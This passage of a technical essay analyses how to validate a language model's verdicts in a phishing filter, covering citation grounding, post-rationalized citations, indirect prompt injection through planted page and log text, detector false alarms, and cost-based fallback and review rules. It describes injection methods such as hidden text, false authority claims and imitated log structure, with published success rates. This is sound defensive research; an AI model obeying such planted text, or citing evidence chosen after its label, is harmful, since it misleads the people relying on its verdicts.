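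A stricter check also rejects more traceable claims. On the held-out claims in *Beyond fabrication*, the model-based verifier accepted 102 claims, of which 91 were traceable, and it found 97% of the traceable claims. When the verifier and the strict program both had to agree, 52 claims passed, of which 51 were traceable. This removed 10 of the 11 wrong acceptances, but also 40 of the 91 correct ones. *Beyond fabrication* warns that treating "not certified" as "not supported" would be wrong in most cases. It recommends using the program to certify what it can and the model to sort the remaining claims for human review.

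To reduce false rejections, VeriTrail lets an operator require several consecutive "Not Fully Supported" results before a claim counts as unsupported. After the first, the search widens to sources from which the model had selected nothing, in case the model overlooked something. Requiring more of these results takes more model calls.

The last check is coverage, because the record can leave out the most important fact even if every citation supports the sentence it accompanies. In the example, the record does not mention that the form sends passwords to a third domain, which e4 shows.

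The FEVER score, FEVER's original scoring rule from 2018, counts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the label is right and the system has returned at least one complete set of the evidence sentences that people marked. A live filter cannot use this rule directly, because nobody has marked the right evidence for a new page. The filter instead needs a list of what a sound verdict must address.

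*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws up such a list for each task to check AI agents' work on computer tasks. One model writes the requirements from the task description and the starting state. It isn't shown the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to, say, passing the tests it was given. Another model then checks the list by looking for a wrong result that would meet every requirement or a correct result that would fail one.

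Other models propose, run and review the checks, but ordinary code computes the verdict. A result can be verified only if it has at least one requirement and every requirement holds. Requiring at least one prevents the empty-list error in VERITYGATE. A check that crashes or times out doesn't count as evidence for the result.

Sun and colleagues used the system to choose the best of five attempts at each task. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it received credit for 30, compared with 24 when the same model scored the attempts. The comparison somewhat favours their system, because its verdicts fall into a few categories, which makes ties more likely, and a tie earns credit if any of the top-ranked attempts is correct. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the system rejects good work.

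For "legitimate" verdicts, the phishing filter could use a fixed list of questions. Who owns the domain? Where does the form send passwords? If the page uses another company's brand, is it entitled to? Code can check that the record cites the right kind of item for each question, and a model can judge whether the item answers it, but neither check will reveal a question that the designer left out.

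A longer list of citations also leads to more false rejections. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of sound citations and a verdict needs all five of its citations to pass, about 14% of sound verdicts will fail, assuming the errors are independent.

### Why a lenient verdict has nothing to quote

The model can support a "phishing" verdict by citing the harmful content. For the example page, it could cite the request for a Microsoft password in e3 and the form's destination in e4. No passage on the page can establish a "legitimate" verdict, because that verdict means the page contains nothing harmful.

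The FEVER score accounts for this by requiring no evidence for the label "not enough information", but VERDI's grounding score makes no such exception. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a judge checks a generated text against a candidate's résumé. It finds two claims in the résumé and correctly concludes that a third, about leading a team, is invented. Because it has no passage to quote for the third claim, its grounding score is only two-thirds.

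If the phishing filter blocked every page whose verdict lacked a quotation, it would mostly block legitimate pages. The model might also learn to fill the quotation field with any available text. In the earlier reply about Northfield Supplies, for example, the model supported its claim about the domain's owner only with words that anyone can put on a page.

A lenient verdict needs other kinds of support, the simplest of which is a trusted register. If the company's supplier list links the domain to Northfield Supplies, the program can look up the entry itself and compare the domain character by character. The entry shows who owns the domain, but it can be out of date, and someone may still have broken into the supplier's website.

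An exemption clause is a written rule permitting something that would otherwise look harmful. For example, a company that sends its staff fake phishing emails as training might exempt pages on a named server during a named week. To apply such a clause, the record has to cite both the clause and evidence that its conditions are met. The model's claim about a university exercise would fail this test, because no clause covers the domain and the only evidence of an exercise is the page's own text.

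Many legitimate pages are in no register and under no exemption. For these, the best available support is a record of what the filter inspected. The record might list the loaded page and screenshot, one form that sends data to the page's own domain, and a logo comparison that found no match among 200 often-imitated brands. The filter's code should write this record from its logs, since a model's answer can cite a screenshot that never loaded.

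An inspection record can show only that certain tests found nothing, so it should distinguish those tests from any that could not run. Torres and colleagues use a separate field for missing evidence for a similar purpose. In Sun and colleagues' system, a result is at most "partial" if a required check was unavailable, even if all the others succeeded.

VERDI's sample prompt doesn't make this distinction. It instructs the judge to approve a text that makes no specific claims, because nothing in it can be inaccurate. That rule is sensible for VERDI's purpose, but a phishing filter that used it would admit a page whose text is all in an image the filter failed to read.

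### Whether to lower an ungrounded severe verdict

Suppose the model labels a page "phishing" and quotes "Verify your Microsoft account", but the program cannot find those words in the HTML. One could argue that the program should drop the unsupported label and allow the page, as a court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove its case.

A quotation check can fail even when the model did not invent the quotation. The model may have read the words from an image in the screenshot, or the page may use lookalike characters that the search doesn't match. A phishing page's owner can arrange either on purpose, so if a failed check changed the verdict from "phishing" to "legitimate", the owner could evade detection by making the page hard to quote.

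A failed check also isn't evidence for the opposite label. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) rank a model's answers with a method that gives zero weight to any judgment that cites no available evidence, whether it says a requirement is met or violated. Sun and colleagues require conclusive evidence before their system declares a result refuted. Without it, the result becomes "unverified", which ranks above "refuted" but below any kind of pass.

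The phishing filter can follow the same principle. When a "phishing" verdict is ungrounded, the filter can return it to the model for a better citation or send it to a person, especially if a false block would do serious harm. It should change the verdict to "legitimate" only if separate evidence, such as a register entry, supports that label and a second check does not confirm the objection behind the "phishing" verdict. A message from a known supplier might meet both conditions, but one from an unknown domain would not.

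### Citations chosen after the label

A verdict can pass all six checks even if the model chose its label first and looked for evidence afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. It tested Command R+, a model that answers questions from retrieved documents and cites them. After the model cited a document for a statement, the researchers added the same statement to another document, in some cases a random one, and checked whether the model would then cite the altered document. They took such citations as a sign of post-rationalization and conjectured that it is common. Reading the citations this way is open to dispute, because the altered document does contain the statement.

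Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with an added control. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful, meaning the model had not used the source. They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the base model, and one did so slightly more often. Rewarding a filter's model for correct labels may likewise fail to make its citations more faithful.

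For a single verdict, it may not matter if the model finds its citation after choosing a label. A register entry that proves who owns a domain does so whether or not the model read it before deciding. The danger is greater with weak evidence and long pages, because the model can search hundreds of sentences for one that seems to fit the label it has already chosen. The citation is then little evidence that the label is right, and a reviewer may learn nothing from it about why the model chose that label.

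Torres and colleagues test for "decorative citations" by removing an important piece of cited evidence and running the model again. The model should then stop citing the missing item and adjust its reasoning or recommendation. It did so in 57% of cases with the evidence bundle alone and in 76% with the full system, which includes such tests.

For the example page, the filter would remove e2 and ask the model again. If the label stays "legitimate", the sentence about the course was probably not the reason for it. If the label changes to "phishing", it depended on a sentence that the page's owner could have planted. Either result is a reason to distrust the original record. The test requires a second model call, and it can mislead when either of two items is enough to produce the label, because removing one leaves the label unchanged even if the model relied on it.

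Consistent reasoning does not guarantee a correct verdict either. Qi and colleagues examined a judge's errors on FEVER claims and found that in 59% of them, at least four-fifths of the reasoning steps agreed with the wrong verdict. In these cases, the judge had misread the evidence or misjudged a borderline claim, and no inconsistency revealed the error.

### Extra documents can change the verdict

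Several of these checks work better when the model has more evidence, such as register entries and policy clauses, but extra text can itself change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages did not make the requests safer, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

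On average, the guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of the requests, with rates ranging from 3% to 24% between guards. An average of 72% of the changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Every request was harmful, so each of those changes meant that a guard missed a harmful request it had previously caught. When the guards judged other models' responses instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Of the 150 such changes that She and colleagues labelled by hand, 64% were for the worse.

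One passage caused most of the effect, and adding more made little difference. Random passages also changed verdicts, though for most guards somewhat less often than relevant ones. Asking the guard to reason for longer, or using a prompt that accounted for the added passages, helped only slightly.

These guards judged requests to chatbots, so the rates may not carry over to web pages and register entries. The result is still a reason to keep evidence out of the model's input when code can use it directly. The phishing filter's code can look up the domain after the model has answered, and can send the entailment model only the claim and the cited passage. If the first model needs extra documents, an operator can run the same pages with and without them and count how many verdicts change. Nobody has to label the pages first, but someone has to review the changed verdicts to see which were right.

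## Signs that the inspected content steered the model

The grounding check treats the page as evidence, but the page's owner writes most of that evidence and can tailor it to the model. A language model receives its instructions and the page as one stream of text, and it may follow a sentence on the page that it should only have examined. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the model and instead places text where the model will read it.

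### Messages meant for the model

Koide and colleagues point out that an employee sees a phishing page as the browser displays it, while the model also receives metadata, code comments and hidden elements. The model can also read faint or tiny text that a person overlooks. The page's owner can therefore include text meant for the model without alerting the employee.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied models that read logs for a company's security staff. A server logs the address a visitor requested, the visitor's browser name and the username in a login attempt. An intruder chooses all of these, so a request that probes the server for weaknesses can also carry a message to the model that later reads the log.

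Such a message can produce a false lenient label, usually by offering an innocent explanation or giving the model a different role. It can also cause a refusal, an unreadable record or a timeout, but a fail-closed filter blocks the page in all of these cases. An attacker who wants a phishing page admitted therefore needs a readable record with the label "legitimate", though the other outcomes may suit someone who wants a legitimate page blocked.

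It isn't clear that many phishing sites try prompt injection yet. Koide and colleagues searched urlscan.io, a service that scans websites, for malicious sites containing typical injection phrases and found no clear case. A keyword search would miss unusual wording and text in images, so such sites may still exist. But if injections are rare, most alarms from even a fairly accurate detector will be false.

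### Broken formats

The easiest sign of manipulation to detect is a record that violates the schema, but it is weak evidence of an attack because models also break formats on their own. In a test without deliberate attacks on the checker, PolicyGuard's main model returned invalid JSON for about one prompt in ten.

The prompt of InjectDefuser, Koide and colleagues' defence, can also cause a violation when nothing has manipulated the model. It tells the model to answer "unknown" if the evidence is insufficient, but it defines the verdict field as true or false. If the model puts "unknown" in that field, the validator may treat the result as a sign of manipulation.

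A schema check also misses every false verdict in the correct format. Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini on 120 malicious log entries containing a false claim of authority, such as a note that appears to come from the security team. With a bare prompt, the model labelled 68% of the entries benign. When the prompt marked each field and described its content as untrusted, the figure fell to 15%. Adding a step that forced every answer into a fixed set of labels raised it to 33%, so a third of the entries received a false label in the correct format. They suggest that the restricted choice made the model defer more to the false authority, but this is doubtful because they applied the restriction after the model had answered.

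Summaries are even harder to check. When the planted text imitated the end of the log, 96% of the summaries written with the bare prompt omitted the attack, played it down or otherwise accepted the planted conclusion. None contained the label "benign", so a program searching for that label would have flagged none of them.

### Text that looks like an instruction

A validator can also search the page for instructions to a model. The best-known kind, a direct command to disregard earlier instructions, was a poor sign of steering in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test because it never produced a false "benign". The messages that worked were false claims of authority and imitations of the log's structure, which resemble ordinary administrative text.

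When Koide and colleagues put a command of this kind into web addresses, GPT-5 with the simplest prompt refused to answer every time, so a fail-closed filter would have blocked all those pages. A detector tuned to that wording would mostly find attacks that the filter already stops, at least with these models, and could miss those that get a page admitted.

Detectors also react to harmless uses of suspicious words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave five detectors 113 harmless prompts, each with three added words that are common in attacks. They then removed those words and ran the prompts again. For comparison, they used nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the share that each detector wrongly flagged:

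| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

For ProtectAIv2, removing the attack words eliminated more than half of the false alarms. Li and colleagues attribute increases of 40 to 50 percentage points to such words, but those figures come from comparing different sets of prompts. LakeraGuard's false-alarm rate was 49 points higher on the prompts with attack words than on the ordinary ones, but removing the words lowered it by only 11 points, so something else about those prompts must have caused most of the difference.

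FMOPS and Deepset flagged about two-thirds of the ordinary prompts, so an alarm from either detector would be weak evidence of an attack even if that detector caught every attack.

These figures may not carry over to web pages, which give a detector more text to react to. According to *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, most detection research concerns direct injection, and few studies cover instructions that arrive through outside content.

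Suppose PromptGuard2's 7.4% false-positive rate did carry over, and that 100 of 10,000 pages are phishing, ten of which contain a message for the model. A detector that caught all ten would also flag about 733 of the 9,900 legitimate pages. Some of these might be articles about prompt injection, or a real university's page about its security training. An alarm is a reason to examine the page more closely, but blocking on it alone would stop far more legitimate pages than pages with such a message.

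### A label that contradicts its rationale

Sometimes a message corrupts the label but leaves the reasoning intact. One of Koide and colleagues' test messages asked for an answer in the voice of an animal. GPT-5 replaced the true-or-false value with a nonsense word, but its rationale still noted the unrelated domain and the copied Microsoft branding. The schema check alone catches that record. If the label had been a valid "legitimate", the validator would have needed to compare it with the rationale to catch the error.

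Part of this is simple to do with InjectDefuser's record, which contains a phishing score from 0 to 10 as well as the verdict. Code could reject a record that combines "not phishing" with a score of 9. The validation rules that Koide and colleagues list don't include this comparison. Finding contradictions in the wording of the rationale would require a second model, and the planted message might reach that model too, because rationales often repeat what the page claims.

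When a page deceives a model, the model's label usually still agrees with its rationale. For example, when GPT-5 accepted a false claim that a page belonged to an academic research project, it gave the claim as its reason and chose the wrong label that followed from it.

### Running the page again without the suspect text

The filter can submit the page once in full and once without the text it suspects. If removing the text changes the verdict from "legitimate" to "phishing", that text may have caused the first verdict. This test doesn't depend on recognising particular wording, but the filter must still decide what to remove.

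One option is to remove everything the browser doesn't display, since the employee will never see it. With the simplest prompt, that would have removed the more effective hiding places against GPT-5. Messages in camouflaged but displayed text succeeded on 5.2% of pages, compared with 39.9% across all locations. Against Llama 4 Maverick, messages in displayed elements succeeded 63.2% of the time, and they would be present in both runs because this filter doesn't remove them. An owner can also repeat a false explanation in hidden and displayed text, so matching verdicts from the two runs don't prove that nobody steered the model.

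A changed verdict doesn't prove steering either. In the guard-model tests by She and colleagues, harmless Wikipedia passages changed about one verdict in nine. A third run could serve as a control by removing a similar amount of unsuspicious text. The validator would then reject the verdict only if removing the suspect text changed it and removing the other text did not. This triples the model calls, so it is more practical for doubtful pages than for all traffic.

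### InjectDefuser

InjectDefuser, which Koide and colleagues described in February 2026, surrounds an unmodified model with three layers of defence:

1. *Prompt hardening.* The program encloses the page between markers containing a random identifier, so the owner can't forge the closing marker in advance. It splits the address into its parts, and it instructs the model to treat the page as untrusted and to reject excuses such as research or training.
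2. *An allowlist.* A small model extracts a brand name from the page's title and metadata. The program searches a database for similar names and adds the brands' genuine domains to the prompt.
3. *Output validation.* The program checks the JSON syntax, required fields, data types, permitted ranges and unexpected fields. It corrects minor violations and flags serious ones as possible injection.

The allowlist also has to offset a side effect of the first layer. A model looking for injection may mistake an ordinary message on a genuine site for an attack and label the site as phishing.

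For the main test, Koide and colleagues imitated the login pages of ten well-known brands and inserted each of 25 messages in each of eight locations, which made 2,000 phishing pages. They gave the pages domains of random letters, which should have made them easy to recognise as phishing. They wrote the messages without assuming any knowledge of the filter's prompt or field names.

They compared InjectDefuser with the simple question from the first section and with a detailed prompt that described how to analyse a page. The table gives the share of pages on which the attack succeeded by their measure:

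| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

For GPT-5, successful attacks fell from 797 to 201 with the detailed prompt and to 5 with InjectDefuser, so about three-quarters of the reduction came from better instructions on how to judge a page. The same instructions made Grok 4 Fast more vulnerable. In a separate test with messages only in the address, however, attacks on the same model succeeded on 8% of pages with InjectDefuser and 2% with the detailed prompt.

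The result for Llama 4 is the most worrying, because attacks succeeded on more than three in five pages even though the allowlist held the genuine domains of every company the pages imitated. Koide and colleagues had built the list from the brands in the test. A real filter's allowlist would have gaps, but they expect attacks on less familiar brands to succeed more often even if the list covers those brands.

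The models also differed in how often their rationales explicitly mentioned the injection. Where InjectDefuser prevented the attack, GPT-5's rationales did so on 871 of 1,995 pages and Llama 4's on 3 of 767. An operator who counted these mentions to estimate how often pages carry hidden injections would get very different totals from the two models for the same traffic.

The 2,000 phishing pages can't be used to measure false blocks. A separate test on legitimate pages is needed to show how well the allowlist stops a model that is looking for injection from blocking genuine sites.

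InjectDefuser could be too slow for the phishing filter. With GPT-5, processing took an average of 14.65 seconds per site, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser's own work outside the model. The filter's pseudocode sets a ten-second limit, so the filter would block a page with an average processing time before an answer arrived. An operator would need a longer limit or a faster model.

Koide and colleagues never tested output validation alone. They argue that the layers depend on each other and that removing one would create an unrealistic configuration. This objection is fair for the markers and the allowlist but weaker for validation, which acts after the model has answered. They could have scored the same recorded answers with and without it. Because they didn't, the fall to 0.3% is evidence for the layers together and can't be credited to the validator.

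### What the success measure hides

Koide and colleagues also don't name the label that follows a rejected output. The validator flags a serious violation as possible injection, and their description ends there. This matters for the results, because their success measure adds two kinds of failure together:

```
attack success rate = share of pages with the value "false"
                    + share of pages with no valid value
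```

With "phishing" as the fallback label, the second part would disappear, and the first part alone would be the missed-harm rate.

The published data allow this calculation in only a few cases. All five of GPT-5's failures with InjectDefuser were malformed JSON, which the validator rejects, so a fail-closed program would have admitted none of the 2,000 pages. The score still includes all five as successful attacks.

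The test with messages in the address contained 200 pages. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5 failed on 40, all through refusals, so a fail-closed rule would have reduced its missed harms to zero. Llama 4 seldom refused, and most of its 44 failures were false "legitimate" labels, which the rule would not have changed. Grok 4 Fast failed on 67, mainly because of content-filter errors but partly because of false labels. Koide and colleagues do not give separate counts for the two.

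The other results on the 2,000 pages don't separate false labels from invalid answers. The type of message can't be used to separate them either, because a request for a strange format can also impair the model's judgement. Koide and colleagues found that models occupied with complex formatting overlooked mismatched domains. The 61.7% for Llama 4 is therefore only an upper limit on what a fail-closed version would have admitted in this test.

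Koide and colleagues call this option a "fail-close strategy". They accept that treating failures as malicious would neutralise the attacks that cause them, but warn that it would also block legitimate pages when unrelated faults occur. They leave open whether the policy is practical. To find out, an operator would have to measure how often the model gives no valid answer on ordinary, legitimate traffic.

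Once a missing value leads to a block, attackers have no reason to provoke refusals or broken records on their own phishing pages, and would probably turn to messages that produce a false label. The test messages did not rely on knowledge of the record's fields, but an attacker who learned the format could try to obtain a false verdict that satisfies every schema rule.

### Planted evidence

False explanations were the most effective messages in the test. With the simplest prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of the relevant pages for GPT-5 and 97.3% for Grok 4 Fast. If the filter also requires citations, the owner's false explanation is the obvious passage for the model to quote.

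The quotation check would then pass, as it did for the sentence about the training course. The entailment test might pass too. If the page says "This is an authorised security exercise", that sentence entails the claim that the page is an authorised exercise, even though nobody has established that the sentence is true.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite specific log fields for any benign judgement, and that it not recommend inaction without explicit evidence that a program can check. The check must also account for who controls each field. Pandey and Bhujang treat the browser name, the requested address and the attempted username as attacker-controlled, so a "benign" label that cites only the browser name should fail. A label that cites the server's own record of rejecting the request would have better support.

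The phishing filter can classify its evidence in the same way:

| Evidence | Who controls it | Support for "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Page text, metadata and images | The page's owner | None |
| Form's destination | The page's owner, though code can observe it | Weak, since a phishing site can collect passwords on its own domain |
| Domain's registration date | The registry records it | Weak, since an attacker can buy an old domain |
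| Entry in the company's supplier register | The company | Strong, if someone verifies each new entry |

The page's own text can still support a "phishing" verdict, because the owner has little reason to plant evidence of phishing. For example, a request for a Microsoft password on an unrelated domain is useful evidence. A validator can therefore require independent evidence for the lenient label but not for the severe one. This reasoning fails for pages where outsiders can post, because one of them might plant evidence to get the page blocked.

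A lookup in a trusted database can still fail if the search term comes from the inspected page. InjectDefuser's program looks up genuine domains in a database that the page's owner can't edit, but it searches for a brand name taken from the page's title and metadata, which the owner wrote. If the extracted name is wrong or missing, the search may return nothing useful. Koide and colleagues tested a similar step, in which four models read the brand from a screenshot, on 40 pages with planted text. GPT-5 failed on 12.5% of them. In some of the failures across the four models, the model named an invented organisation that appeared only in the planted text.

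The filter can avoid this problem by looking up who owns the domain it actually contacted. An owner can choose a misleading domain, but can't make a connection to `northgate-courses.example` look to the filter like a connection to Microsoft's domain. If a claimed brand matters, code can then compare the domain's owner with the brand's owner.

It also matters whether code or the model applies the trusted evidence. InjectDefuser adds the genuine domains to the prompt, where the model weighs them against the page's claims and may still accept those claims. Code would always detect that a domain of random letters is not on Microsoft's list, provided the lookup had found the right brand. But blocking on that mismatch alone could block legitimate pages, such as news articles that mention Microsoft or shops that let customers sign in with a Google account. It is safer to let an exact match support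 admission and to ensure that no text on the page can substitute for that match.

Koide and colleagues suggest building a larger allowlist from trusted sources such as Tranco, a ranking of popular websites. Popularity is a reasonable clue to who runs a company's main site, but it is less useful for a hosting service where anyone can publish. A phishing page on such a service shares its domain with thousands of honest pages, so the filter needs evidence about the particular account or page before it can use the list to support a "legitimate" verdict.

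## Choosing the fallback label

When the validator rejects a record, the employee is still waiting for the page, so the program has to assign a label without a reliable verdict. PolicyGuard's written rule is to block, while Shavit's jailbreak detector treats an unreadable segment as safe. Either choice can be right, depending on how likely the rejected items are to be harmful and how serious each kind of mistake is.

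### The threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, given the check that failed and whatever label the model returned. Let B be the cost of a false block and M the cost of a missed harm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

```
block:  (1 − p) × B
admit:  p × M

Blocking is cheaper when  p × M > (1 − p) × B,
which is the same as      p > B / (B + M).
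```

Ling and Sheng (2008) derive the same threshold for any two-label classifier in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false block, the threshold falls to 1/51, or 1.96%, so the program should block even a page that is 97% likely to be harmless.

The threshold can also vary by item. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 3.8%, but a $20 payment only if it exceeds 34%. A phishing filter could likewise set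 a higher M for pages that ask for a password.

Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from inconsistent baselines. He criticises a public loan data set whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although refusing either has the same effect on the bank's cash flow. For the phishing filter, the safest method is to compare the costs of blocking and admitting the same page. The difference is B if the page is harmless and M if it is harmful.

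### One day's failures

Suppose a filter receives 100,000 items a day, 1% of them harmful, and its checks fail more often on harmful items:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Share that fail a check | 10% | 2% |
| Failures | 100 | 1,980 |

Of the 2,080 failures, 100 are harmful, so p is 4.8%, which is above the 1.96% threshold for M = 50B. Blocking all the failures gives a loss of 1,980B, and admitting them all gives a loss of 100M, or 5,000B.

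If checks instead fail on 2% of items in both groups, there are 20 harmful failures and still 1,980 harmless ones. That makes p 1%, the same as the base rate, so a failure no longer gives any information about whether an item is harmful. Blocking the failures still gives a loss of 1,980B, but admitting them gives a loss of only 1,000B. The severe label is therefore the worse fallback, even though a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrongly blocked item.

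The designer doesn't need an exact value for M. With the failure rates in the table, blocking is the better fallback if a missed harm is worse than about 20 false blocks. With equal failure rates, the threshold rises to 99. Most operators could judge whether a missed harm is above the threshold more easily than they could put a price on a stolen password.

The base rate matters as much as the costs. If only 0.1% of items were harmful, and the checks still failed on 10% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones, then 100,000 items would produce 10 harmful failures and 1,998 harmless ones. p would be about 0.5%, and the lenient label would be the better fallback. Ling and Sheng point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the share of harmful items has the same effect as doubling M or halving B.

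### Which check failed, and what the model said

The 4.8% is an average over every kind of failure. Random timeouts have a p close to the base rate, but refusals may have a higher p in some filters. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language. For almost all the models, the refused texts were more toxic on average than the data sets they came from. A filter for hateful content could therefore reasonably treat a refusal as evidence of harm. A phishing page contains no such language, so the operator of a phishing filter would have to measure p for refusals.

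The rejected label is also evidence. Suppose the day's 2,080 failures all came with a readable label and divide like this:

| Rejected label | Harmful | Harmless | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "phishing" | 70 | 80 | 47% |
| "legitimate" | 30 | 1,900 | 1.6% |

Admitting the pages with a rejected "legitimate" verdict gives a lower expected loss than blocking them, because p for those pages is below the threshold, even though the pooled figure of 4.8% is above it. Following the model's labels gives a total loss of 80B + 30M, or 1,580B, compared with 1,980B for blocking all the failures. The failed check is evidence against the "legitimate" label, but here it is too weak to justify a block. If more than 38 of the harmful failures had carried that label, blocking would have given the lower loss. In real systems, the share of rejected verdicts that were correct varies widely.

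In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested whether lenient and severe verdicts need separate error estimates. They used three safety classifiers, models that label a chatbot exchange safe or unsafe. A probe, a small statistical model that reads the classifier's internal state, estimated the probability that each verdict was wrong under the operator's policy. They had another model, GPT-5-Nano, apply the written policy to decide which verdicts were wrong.

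One version used a single probe for all verdicts, and the other used separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. After correction, the two-probe version's verdicts agreed with the policy more often in all 60 paired comparisons. The average gain ranged from 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points across the combinations of classifier and data set.

Sandoval and Topcu show why pooling causes errors. At any given score, the best pooled estimate is the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by size. Suppose 90% of the verdicts with a given score are "safe" and 98% of those are right, while 80% of the "unsafe" ones are right. The pooled estimate is then 96.2%, which is about 2 points too low for "safe" verdicts and 16 points too high for "unsafe" ones.

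Their program reverses a verdict if its estimated probability of being correct is below 50%. Depending on the classifier and the data set, it caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed. Where it caught 81%, false blocks rose from 1.8% to 8.8% of safe items. With another classifier, WildGuard, on the same data set, it caught 38%, and false blocks fell from 12.0% to 6.7%. A fail-closed validator that falls back to "block" cannot lower false blocks in this way.

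A 50% cut-off gives the two mistakes equal weight. With M = 50B, the program should reverse a "safe" verdict if the verdict's chance of being wrong exceeds 1.96%, and an "unsafe" verdict only if that chance exceeds 98.04%. Cut-offs this extreme require very accurate probabilities. Sandoval and Topcu report an average calibration error of 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, which is small compared with a 50% cut-off but more than half the size of a 1.96% one.

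The method's results also depend on whose labels count as correct. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same corrections against the data sets' human labels, agreement fell for two of the six combinations. The operator also needs access to the classifier's internal state, which commercial services seldom provide. When a probe read only the classifier's confidence score, the share of missed unsafe items it caught was 9 to 49 percentage points lower.

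### Human review as a third choice

The program can also ask a person. The theory for this option comes from Chow (1957), whose analysis of machines that read printed characters penalized both misreading a character and declining to name it. Statisticians call declining to label an item the "reject option", but a validator that rejects a verdict may still assign a label.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule for the case in which every mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, where c is less than 0.5. The classifier should abstain if its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. If c = 0.2, for example, it names a label only if that label is more than 80% likely.

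A filter needs a version with unequal costs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule, which is to abstain if even the best label has a higher expected cost than abstaining. If R is the cost of a review, the phishing filter's rule becomes:

```
admit   if  p < R / M
block   if  p > 1 − R / B
review  if  p lies between them
```

With M = 50B and R = 0.5B, the program admits items with less than a 1% chance of being harmful, blocks those above 50% and sends the rest to a person. The day's failures, at 4.8%, would go to review, with an expected loss of 0.5B each, compared with 0.95B for blocking and 2.4B for admitting. If R were 0.98B or more, there would be no range left between the two cut-offs, and the program should never ask for a review. When missed harms are far worse than false blocks, review is therefore worthwhile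 only if R is less than B.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) writes the cost of consulting an expert as a fixed fee plus a penalty whenever the expert is wrong. With two kinds of mistake, this becomes:

```
R = r + p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × B

r = staff time and delay for one item
m = share of harmful items that the reviewer admits
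f = share of harmless items that the reviewer blocks
```

On the day's failures, a reviewer who admits 5% of the harmful items and blocks 2% of the harmless ones adds an average loss of 0.14B per item through mistakes. Review then has a lower total loss than blocking as long as r is below 0.81B. If the reviewer instead admits 20% of the harmful items, which is plausible for someone who sees about 20 harmless pages for every harmful one, r has to be below 0.45B.

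The same reasoning applies if the second opinion comes from a larger model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the best policy passes an item to the second model when the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of using it.

Many operators have a fixed number of reviewers and no clear price for a review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this case, in which the limit is how fast people can process the items. Franc and colleagues prove that a limit on the number of abstentions leads to the same kind of rule. The program should pass on the items for which its own best choice has the highest expected cost:

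| p | Cheaper automatic choice | Its expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | admit | 0.25B |
| 1.96% | either | 0.98B |
| 4.8% | block | 0.95B |
| 50% | block | 0.50B |
| 90% | block | 0.10B |

The expected harm from letting the program decide alone is highest at the threshold, so the few available reviewers should mostly see pages with a p of a few per cent. The most suspicious pages need review less because the program can block them with little risk of a mistake.

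These calculations require good estimates of p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are not available in practice, and that the error costs are usually unknown too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make Chow's single threshold suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

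A model's stated confidence is a particularly poor substitute for p. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested a system that either acts on its own label or sends the case to a person. When the system ranked cases by the language model's stated probability, it could handle almost none automatically while keeping 95% accuracy. With a separately calibrated score, it could handle 42%.

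### Attackers change the probability

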